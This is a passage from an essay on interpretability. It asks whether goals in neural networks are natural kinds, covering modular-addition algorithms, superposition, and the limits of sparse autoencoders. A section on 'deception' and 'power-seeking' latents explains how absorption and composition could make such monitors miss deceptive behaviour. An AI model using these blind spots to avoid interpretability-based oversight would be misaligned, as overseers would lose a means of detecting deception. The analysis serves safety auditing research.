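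Chess shows why this assumption is wrong. People can play it with a traditional set, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules will learn nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces. But shape can help an observer who has to work out the rules by watching a game. In a traditional set, the pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move in the same way. That clue is useful even though the coconuts may not offer it.

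Interpretability researchers are like the observer who doesn't know the rules. By studying one network, they might discover that what looks like a single goal is really two, or that the network tracks a wall rather than a coin. They could then use behavioural experiments to test whether the same is true of other networks, even if those networks' internals look completely different.

The analogy assumes that the people with the coconuts are playing chess. But two networks that have behaved alike so far may have different goals. Studying the internals of one network can suggest what to look for in the other, but it can't show that it is there.

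### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard draw a more pessimistic conclusion from multiple realizability. They tested whether classifiers could tell from a network's raw weights which of two tasks it performed. Both tasks involved separating two groups of points, each sampled from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The means and variances differed between the tasks, but a linear rule could always separate the groups. Linear and non-linear classifiers both failed to identify the task, even with up to 1,000 networks. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because there are so many ways to realise each task.

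Rajcic and Søgaard don't report how many layers the networks had, how large the layers were, where the groups of points were centred or how the classifiers worked. These details matter. For example, if the points are single numbers, with groups centred on −1 and 1 in the first task and on −2 and 2 in the second, the rule "is the number above zero?" solves both tasks. The networks might then all have learned the same function, leaving no difference for a classifier to find. Rajcic and Søgaard also don't report testing a classifier on the networks' activations or on the functions the networks computed. And sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a very weak sense.

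Even if none of these omissions matters, the failure doesn't show that the networks lacked information about their tasks. A very small example makes this clear. Take a linear network with two layers, which multiplies its input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ by a matrix $W_1$ and then combines the results using the weights $w_2$. Here are two versions:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; w_2 = (1, -1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},\; w_2 = (0.5, -0.25)$$

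If the input is (3, 1), the first network's middle layer contains (3, 1), and its output is 3 − 1 = 2. The second network's middle layer contains (6, 4), and its output is 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. They give the same output for every other input too, because in both cases

$$w_2 W_1 = (1, -1)$$

Both networks compute $x_1 - x_2$, although all four of their non-zero weights differ. Infinitely many other networks compute it too, because replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $w_2$ with $w_2A^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$.

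The same weights can also contribute to different functions. If $w_2$ is (1, −1) and the diagonal entries of $W_1$ are 1 and −1, the network computes $x_1 + x_2$. To tell the two functions apart, a classifier has to learn to multiply certain pairs of weights. A network with two inputs and 100 neurons in its middle layer would have 300 weights (ignoring any constants added to each neuron), which form 44,850 pairs. Only 200 of those pairs matter, and the classifier would have at most 1,000 networks to learn them from. It isn't surprising if even a non-linear classifier fails. But someone who knows how the layers fit together can multiply them and compare the results.

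The experiment is a good reason not to expect a goal to have a fixed signature in raw weights, but not to think the goal is absent, since the weights determine everything the network does with a given input. It is also unclear whether the two small networks are different realisations in an interesting sense. Kenneth Aizawa counts "compensatory differences", where a change in one part makes up for a change in another, as genuine multiple realisation. Someone persuaded by the corkscrew example might reply that doubling a number and then halving it matters no more than a change of metal.

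Larger networks are harder to compare because the non-linear steps between their layers prevent researchers from reducing them to a single product. Researchers have to work out which differences cancel instead.

### Adding around a circle

The best-studied attempt to do this uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers have trained many small networks on this task, with moduli (the numbers at which counting starts again) such as 59.

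In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network appeared to do it. It represented each number as a point on a circle, and seemed to add two numbers by adding their angles. Other researchers later called this algorithm the "clock". The same year, Zhong and colleagues reported a second algorithm, the "pizza", which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. If $n$ is the modulus and $f$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to $n-1$ go round the circle, the two algorithms turn $a$ and $b$ into these points:

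$$\text{clock: } \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi f(a+b)}{n},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi f(a+b)}{n}\right)$$

$$\text{pizza: } \cos\tfrac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\left(\cos\tfrac{\pi f(a+b)}{n},\; \sin\tfrac{\pi f(a+b)}{n}\right)$$

On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4. The clock algorithm puts both sums at the 4. The pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers, which is in the direction of the 2 for both sums but farther from the centre for 1 + 3, because 1 and 3 are closer together. The sum 5 + 11 also makes 4, but those two numbers are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre and has no direction. A network that works this way needs several circles with different values of $f$, so that numbers that are opposite or nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

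According to Zhong and colleagues, the algorithm a network learned depended on its attention, the component that controls how much information it takes from each part of the input. Networks that could learn their attention tended to use the clock algorithm, while networks with fixed, equal attention used the pizza algorithm. Some networks seemed to use both. These results looked like a clear case of two mechanisms computing the same function.

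In one of two 2025 follow-ups, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and the solutions found by simpler networks without attention are all versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the looser version that the networks use, neurons with one value of $f$ narrow the answer to a group of candidates, neurons with another value narrow it to a different group, and the correct answer is the one that fits all of them best. McCracken and colleagues compare the variants to programs that use the same search procedure but store their data differently, such as in a linked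 list or a queue.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They downloaded trained networks of both types from Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by their value of $f$, and examined a group from each. In both types, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The clock would have produced a ring. Both types also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of the pizza.

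But one type of network, which received the two numbers side by side, did differ. Its points formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which took four dimensions to describe. A torus keeps the two numbers separate, but a disc records only the sum of the points that represent them, which is the same for 5 + 9 as for 9 + 5. A probe trained to identify the first number should therefore work on that layer of the torus network and largely fail on a disc network, even though both networks add correctly.

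Whether all these networks have the same mechanism depends on the level of detail, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect. They share an abstract algorithm, but they fall into two groups by geometry, and their weights can differ from one network to the next. Each of these claims can be checked. The history also suggests caution about claims of multiple realization, since what looked like two algorithms in 2023 looked like one by the end of 2025.

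Adding numbers isn't a goal, and a goal that involves perception, planning and action can probably be realised by a much wider variety of mechanisms. A large language model might also have several mechanisms for the same task, as some of the addition networks at first seemed to.

### Goals within one family of models

Kim's proposal fits neural networks well. Kim suggests looking for "local reductions", each of which applies to systems with one type of structure, rather than for one physical state that realises pain in every creature. David Lewis had made a similar point in 1969 with a lottery example. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. Similarly, one direction in activation space could realise a goal in one family of models, while a different direction, or something other than a direction, realises it in another.

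For networks, a structural type might be one model and its copies, or several models trained further from the same base model. A goal could be a natural kind within such a type even if no separately trained network contained the same structure.

Even one family might be too broad, because developers might train two copies of a base model so differently that the structure survives in only one of them. The philosopher Terence Horgan has suggested that multiple realisation might occur even within a single person at a single moment, and Kim allows for alternative mechanisms inside one system. If a network had two mechanisms for the same goal, the goal would be harder to remove than to find, because it could survive the loss of one mechanism. Similarly, when Hilton and colleagues blinded their CoinRun agent to buzzsaws, it still detected some of them by another route.

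A goal might also be a kind across more than one family. If a task has only a few good solutions, separately trained networks may arrive at the same one, as most of the addition networks did. Researchers can measure how often this happens with representations in larger networks. Multiple realisability means they can't assume a goal will look the same in every network, but it doesn't prevent them from finding the goal in a particular one.

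## Superposition and feature splitting

To find a goal inside a network, researchers first have to divide its activations into meaningful parts. Single neurons turned out to be poor units for this. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do better, but the parts they find depend on choices the researcher makes, such as how many to look for. If the parts were natural kinds, the results shouldn't depend much on those choices.

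### Why neurons were poor units

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. This is easy to miss, because people usually label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators do this for BERT, an early language model, with sentences from four collections of text. One neuron got three confident but incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators found patterns about as often for neurons (80% of sets of top sentences) as for random directions, which mix the neurons in arbitrary proportions (82%). They found patterns in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

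One explanation is that networks store features along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "in French" and "mentions a dog", along perpendicular directions. If both directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features. But the features don't interfere, so someone who knew their directions could read each of them perfectly. Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues showed that random starting weights can put several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

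### Five features in two dimensions

A layer may also represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it represents five features, some of their directions must overlap. The layer can space them evenly, 72 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel.

If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the direction $w_i$ (an arrow of length 1), the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $w_j$:

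$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ for each active neighbour and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ for each active feature two places away. If every active feature has a value of 1, the later layer gets these readings:

| Active features | Reading for 1 | for 2 | for 3 | for 4 | for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
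| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, a step called a ReLU. If the later layer subtracts 0.31 from every reading and then applies a ReLU, it correctly detects feature 1 when no other feature is active, although the value shrinks to 0.69. It also detects features 1 and 2 when both are active. But features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly in the direction of feature 2, so the layer detects feature 2 and misses features 1 and 3. When all five features are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were.

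Superposition is therefore tolerable only if few features are active at once. If each of the five features is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about one input in 1,000. If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together on 81% of them.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent more sparse features (ones that are rarely active) than they had dimensions, and some of the networks arranged the features in pentagons. Larger layers can fit far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is harder to establish how much large language models rely on superposition, since nobody has a list of their features to check against.

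### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the separate features. It is a small extra network that researchers train on activations $x$ from one place in the network they are studying. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\rm enc}x + b^{\rm enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\rm dec}f(x) + b^{\rm dec}$$

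The first step, the encoder, turns the activations into a long list of numbers called latents. The function $\sigma$ keeps them from being negative, and after training most of them are zero for any given input. The second step, the decoder, gives each latent its own direction, multiplies that direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original activations. These directions are the SAE's dictionary. Apart from an extra term that some versions need, training minimises the loss

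$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many latents. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. $S$ is often the sum of the latents' values, with every decoder direction fixed at length 1 so that training can't shrink the sum merely by lengthening the directions. Another common version, the TopK SAE, drops this penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

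Neither term rewards finding the directions that the network uses. Researchers hope that those directions will also give the most economical description of the activations, and sometimes they do. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues generated artificial activations from four features that were active independently, and an SAE with four latents recovered all of them.

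The reconstruction term, however, gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, whether or not those directions affect what the network does. Braun and colleagues found that one SAE used 593 latents for a direction with no functional effect after the first position in a text, while a version they trained to preserve the network's output used two.

### Splitting, composition and absorption

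The researcher chooses the number of latents in an SAE, and a different number can produce different concepts. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64 and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

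Perhaps the network distinguishes three sorts of base64, and the smaller SAE had combined them. But training can also favor splitting when there is nothing to distinguish. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues used data with only two underlying features, arranged as two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the same team found a binary fact about the position of a name spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on its own small set of prompts and had no obvious meaning.

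A larger dictionary can also combine features that the network keeps separate, which is called composition. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for every combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has a value of 1, the arrow for "blue square" has length $\sqrt{2}$. The larger SAE therefore reduces the sum of the latents' values from 2 to about 1.41 without making the reconstruction worse.

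The dictionary with nine latents has a lower loss, but the one with six is better for prediction. If the network is given a blue star, the smaller dictionary's "blue" latent still applies, whereas the larger dictionary has no latent for blue alone.

Chanin and colleagues discovered a third effect, absorption, in which a general latent is inactive in cases where a more specific one takes over. In another of their artificial tests, a general feature was active on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, but only when the general one was active too. With a separate latent for each, the values add up to an average of 0.30 per input. The SAE can do better by adding the general feature's direction to the specific latent and switching the general latent off whenever the specific one is on. The average is then

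$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$$

The reconstruction is still perfect, and this is essentially what the SAE learned. The four features in the test were all perpendicular to each other, so superposition was not the cause.

They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with a probe's "starts with S" direction as the general latent's was, but it was active about five times as strongly. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell sharply. When they first removed the latent's component along the probe's direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore did represent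 that "short" starts with S, but anyone monitoring the "starts with S" latent would have concluded that it didn't.

*Tree SAE* (2026) gives a similar example, a latent for female names that leaves out "Lily". Categories like these raise the same problem as "grue". "Starts with S" and "starts with S but isn't 'short'" agree on nearly every word a researcher is likely to check, and the exception never appears among the examples that activate the latent most strongly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by other people.

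### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues asked whether there is a right dictionary size, at which the latents match the network's own units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested for these properties mainly on eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

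To test completeness, they "stitched" SAEs together by adding latents from a larger one to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent has supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and is now counting it twice, so they call the addition a reconstruction latent. There were too many combinations to test them all. They therefore used a shortcut, counting a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

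Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel in this sense compared with the SAE with 768 latents. One was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The team expanded the SAE in stages from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping reconstruction latents for their counterparts. Reconstruction improved on average at each stage, so the smaller dictionaries were clearly incomplete.

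Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers therefore trained a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents to break down the 49,152 decoder directions of one SAE. It used about four of its latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The components of the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Those of the latent for the Android operating system included mobile phones and, less obviously, Californian cities.

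In a test, a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions were similar to those in an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

Leask and colleagues did not test uniqueness in a separate experiment, but they found that dictionaries of different sizes contained different mixtures of broad, narrow and composite latents, and none stood out as the correct one. They conclude that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Even among dictionaries of the same size, some latents change with the random starting weights.

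There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that features are not atomic. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that it analysed the dictionary's weights without testing activations or interventions. The network may use "Einstein" as a single unit whose direction happens to lie close to those of related concepts.

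Natural kinds also don't have to be canonical. Chemists knew of many real elements long before the periodic table was complete, and water is a kind even though its molecules consist of atoms. On Dupré's view, the same things can belong to several legitimate classifications. So the results are a good reason not to read an SAE's dictionary as a list of the network's basic parts, but some of its latents could still correspond to kinds.

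### Concepts that aren't single directions

Which concepts an SAE can find depends on its type as well as its size. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type works best when concepts are arranged in a particular way. In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. A JumpReLU SAE, which adds a minimum threshold for each latent, has the same limitation. A TopK SAE separates concepts by angle. It allows the same number of active latents for every input, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

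Concepts don't always fit the assumptions built into an SAE. Some differ in the size of their activations rather than the direction, so angles can't separate them. Others need more than one dimension. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Hindupur and colleagues report that SAEs systematically missed concepts that broke those assumptions. Two researchers who study the same layer with different types of SAE could therefore get different lists of concepts.

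In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied the day, year, colour or temperature in sentences given to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The model's activations traced smooth curves and surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds. Moving the activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so these shapes have some effect on what the model does.

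An SAE could represent such a shape in three ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed set of latents works like a set of coordinates for the whole shape.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own small region.
- Dilution: many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small set accounts for the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found mostly dilution. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents that were active for a particular final digit and others that tracked the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's shorter account of the research, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, shows one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another for extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither suggests that the model has a temperature scale.

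The researchers could recover some of these shapes afterwards by grouping latents by which tended to be active together and which tended to exclude each other. Grouping latents with similar directions worked much less well. Grouping by activity also revealed a shape they hadn't known about, which tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. They describe this grouping as a workaround and think researchers need new tools that look for shapes directly.

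A neat shape isn't necessarily a unit either. Shi and colleagues note that squeezing twelve correlated features, each with a single direction, into too few dimensions can produce a similar circle. GPT-2 Small has a clean circle for the days of the week but answered only 8 of 49 test prompts about days correctly, so finding the circle evidently isn't enough to show that the model can use it.

### The strong feature hypothesis

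Much of the early excitement about SAEs depended on the strong feature hypothesis, which goes beyond the finding that some features have directions. The hypothesis is that everything a network computes consists of operations on features, that each feature has its own direction, and that each has one meaning people can understand in isolation. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole network, and an auditor could check it entry by entry for dangerous features.

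The weaker claim is well supported, since researchers have found many directions that correspond to recognisable features and affect behaviour in the expected way. But these successes don't show that the rest of the network works the same way.

One problem is deciding what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, so it isn't obvious whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both. Enlarging the dictionary won't settle this, because a large enough SAE could reconstruct perfectly by having a separate latent for every piece of text in its training data, and that wouldn't explain anything.

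Some parts of a computation also serve a function but have no meaning that a reader could find in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but the count needn't correspond to anything in its input or output. If a network had a latent for such a count, a researcher who looked at the texts that activate it most would probably give it the wrong label or find none.

Long before SAEs, Dennett made a more general argument that a system can't explicitly represent everything it knows. If a chess program contains an explicit rule about how knights move, something in the program has to apply that rule, and if applying a rule always took another explicit rule, the chain would never end. At some point the program just has to behave in the right way, and Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Similarly, a latent for Arabic text doesn't explain how the network recognises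 Arabic. The network might respond only to the alphabet, or to grammar as well.

If a network's goal is tacit, like the chess program's goal of getting its queen out early in Dennett's anecdote, an SAE could reconstruct the network's activations perfectly and still have no feature for that goal.

A defender of explicit goals can fairly reply that the argument shows only that something in every system is tacit. In a thermostat, the wiring is tacit but the temperature setting is explicit. Researchers still have to investigate each network separately to learn whether a particular goal is explicit in it. The original feature hypothesis, with one direction for each meaning, is probably false. A defender can widen "feature" to include circles and other shapes, since networks seem to represent the days of the week as a circle. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but also vaguer and harder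 to test.

### Hierarchies and better training

Splitting alone is a weak argument against treating latents as kinds, because accepted categories also divide into subcategories. Carbon has several isotopes and mammals belong to several orders, but "carbon" and "mammal" are still good categories. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with uppercase L and another for words starting with lowercase l. They don't consider this a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail might be useful.

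This defence works only if the subdivisions differ in ways that matter. Isotopes differ in mass and stability, but the 1,000 latents that did so well on Makelov's two clusters didn't correspond to any further differences in how the data was generated. The defence also doesn't justify absorption, because members of a narrower category still belong to the broader one, as whales still belong to the mammals.

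A better reply to the evidence of absorption is that researchers can train SAEs differently. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, attribute absorption to the usual penalties, which are computed on each input separately. Their method adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs, using the square root of the sum of a latent's squared values.

The earlier example of a general and a specific feature shows why this helps. In a typical batch of 100 inputs, the general feature is active on 25 and the specific one on five of those. The two penalties rank the solutions in opposite orders:

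| | Sum of values | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | $25 + 5 = 30$ | $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ |
| Absorption | $20 + 5\sqrt{2} \approx 27.1$ | $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$ |

C2R applies the new penalty only to latents with similar directions, because otherwise the penalty would push unrelated concepts together. The argument that C2R prevents absorption also depends on a condition about the relative strength of the features, which held for 88.1% of the pairs Jin and colleagues checked.

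In five training runs on Gemma-2-2B, C2R reduced the absorption score from 0.19 to 0.07 and the average number of latents per concept from 1.10 to 1.04, with no loss of reconstruction quality. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, requires small groups of latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves before larger groups add detail. It had an even lower absorption score, 0.04, but slightly worse reconstruction. On the larger model Qwen3-8B, however, the average number of latents per concept was the same for all four methods.

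These substantial gains suggest that many odd exceptions in older dictionaries came from SAE training rather than from the networks. But the absorption and splitting scores come from a task about the first letters of words, where researchers already know the right categories. The new methods also add their own assumptions. Shi and colleagues point out that a Matryoshka SAE supplies a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in its latents doesn't show that the network uses it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R might suppress genuine distinctions between features with similar directions.

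### A latent labelled "deception"

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They described some of the latents as responding to deception, power-seeking and other topics relevant to safety. When they fixed selected latents at chosen values, the model's output changed in ways that matched those descriptions. Shi and colleagues consider this causal evidence for the individual latents tested, but note that the examples were selected successes and that the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand.

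When a "deception" latent is active, the model may be about to lie, or it may be reading about a con artist or explaining why lying is wrong. A model needs some representation of deception to follow a detective story. The label may also be less informative than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions of some SAEs at random values and trained only the other parameters. Descriptions of the resulting latents still predicted their activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

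An inactive latent is even harder to interpret. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on latents to track deceptive behaviour, because of absorption. If the SAE also has a latent for, say, flattering lies, the general "deception" latent might be inactive when the model tells one. In the calculation above, the saving from absorption is proportional to how often the specific feature occurs, so the general latent may miss the forms of deception that are most common in the training text. The SAE may also have missed some forms altogether. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but the team expected a full list of features to be orders of magnitude longer.

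A latent labeled "power-seeking" might be a composite like "Einstein", made up of politics, ambition and stories about robots. Steering with it would then change all three at once, and an auditor could mistake the result for a drive to gain power. The latent could also cover one region of a larger shape that runs from ordinary ambition to violent conquest. The auditor would then have to find the other latents that cover the shape before drawing conclusions about the model.

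Even a latent that tracked deception perfectly would at most be a candidate for the internal representation that a goal of deceiving people requires. The auditor would still have to show that the latent guides the model's choices and how the model gets around obstacles.

SAEs are more useful here for suggesting which concepts to look for than for establishing whether a model represents them. When an auditor can name a concept in advance, a probe trained on labelled examples often detects it better. None of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested recognised first letters as well as their probes did, and Shi and colleagues describe similar results for other concepts. An auditor who starts from a latent should therefore compare it with a probe, examine related latents as a group, and repeat the analysis with SAEs of different sizes and types. If the latent appears at only one size, its label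 may reflect the choice of SAE more than what the model represents.

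## Whether independent analyses and independent networks agree

An SAE's latents could depend on the random values its training starts from, as well as on its dictionary size and type. A researcher can test this by training a second SAE that differs from the first only in those starting values (its random seed). If the latents are units the network uses, the second SAE should find most of them again. A more demanding test is whether separately trained networks contain the same features.

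### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and looked for latents that the SAEs shared. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one SAE might correspond to latent 9,000 in another. They used an algorithm to pair each latent with exactly one latent in the other SAE, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once for the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

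By this rule, SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even when the researchers compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss an interpretable concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

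Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. Let $e_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ in one of them, and let $e_j^{(k)}$ be the directions in the $k$th of the other 95. The latent's reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

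On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The 30% and 75% figures differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than requiring the encoders to match too. They also let several latents share a partner, but this made little difference, because each team tried the other's pairing method and got nearly the same matches. The SAEs also differed. Those for Llama had eight times as many latents and were applied to a larger model at a different point in its computation. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow, so they would probably have found more agreement with smaller ones.

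Stability also depends on the type of SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues used an ordinary ReLU SAE on the same layer, 81% of its latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But the ReLU SAE accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. Longer training made TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

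### What happens to the unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of latents and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the team switched off four of them for every stable one. Switching off the stable latents still did far more damage. The unstable latents mostly responded to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

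This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for goals, because a feature that constantly influences a model's output should turn up in most runs. But a goal that affects behaviour only in unusual circumstances might rarely be active and have little effect on average, so a latent for it could easily resemble the unstable ones.

The unstable latents are not just noise, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy much the same subspace in every run, meaning the same set of dimensions within the layer's activations, even though the individual directions differ. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has three latents that point along the $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes, and a second has three that point along

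$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2)$$

These directions are also perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so both sets span the same three dimensions. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is $\tfrac23$, below the threshold of 0.7. Under the matching rule, the two SAEs therefore share no features.

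In GPT-2, the subspace of the unstable latents has an effective dimension of about 60% of the total, compared with 80% for the stable latents. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is expected by chance. The stronger evidence is that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the variation in other runs.

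If SAE runs reproduce the same subspace but not the same axes within it, a realist could treat the subspace as part of the network's structure and the latents as one run's coordinates. Two surveyors who lay different grids over the same land will likewise give a church different coordinates but can agree about where it is. The realist then has to give up the idea that each latent's label names a unit in the network. If a goal were stored in such a subspace, researchers could still identify a direction by what it does, for example by finding the one that most changes the network's choices, even if no SAE had a latent pointing that way.

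Instability across SAE runs also doesn't show that the network has no preferred axes. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. All 100 features were equally real, since each had helped generate the data. The researchers say this demonstrates one way instability can arise, but doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

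### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

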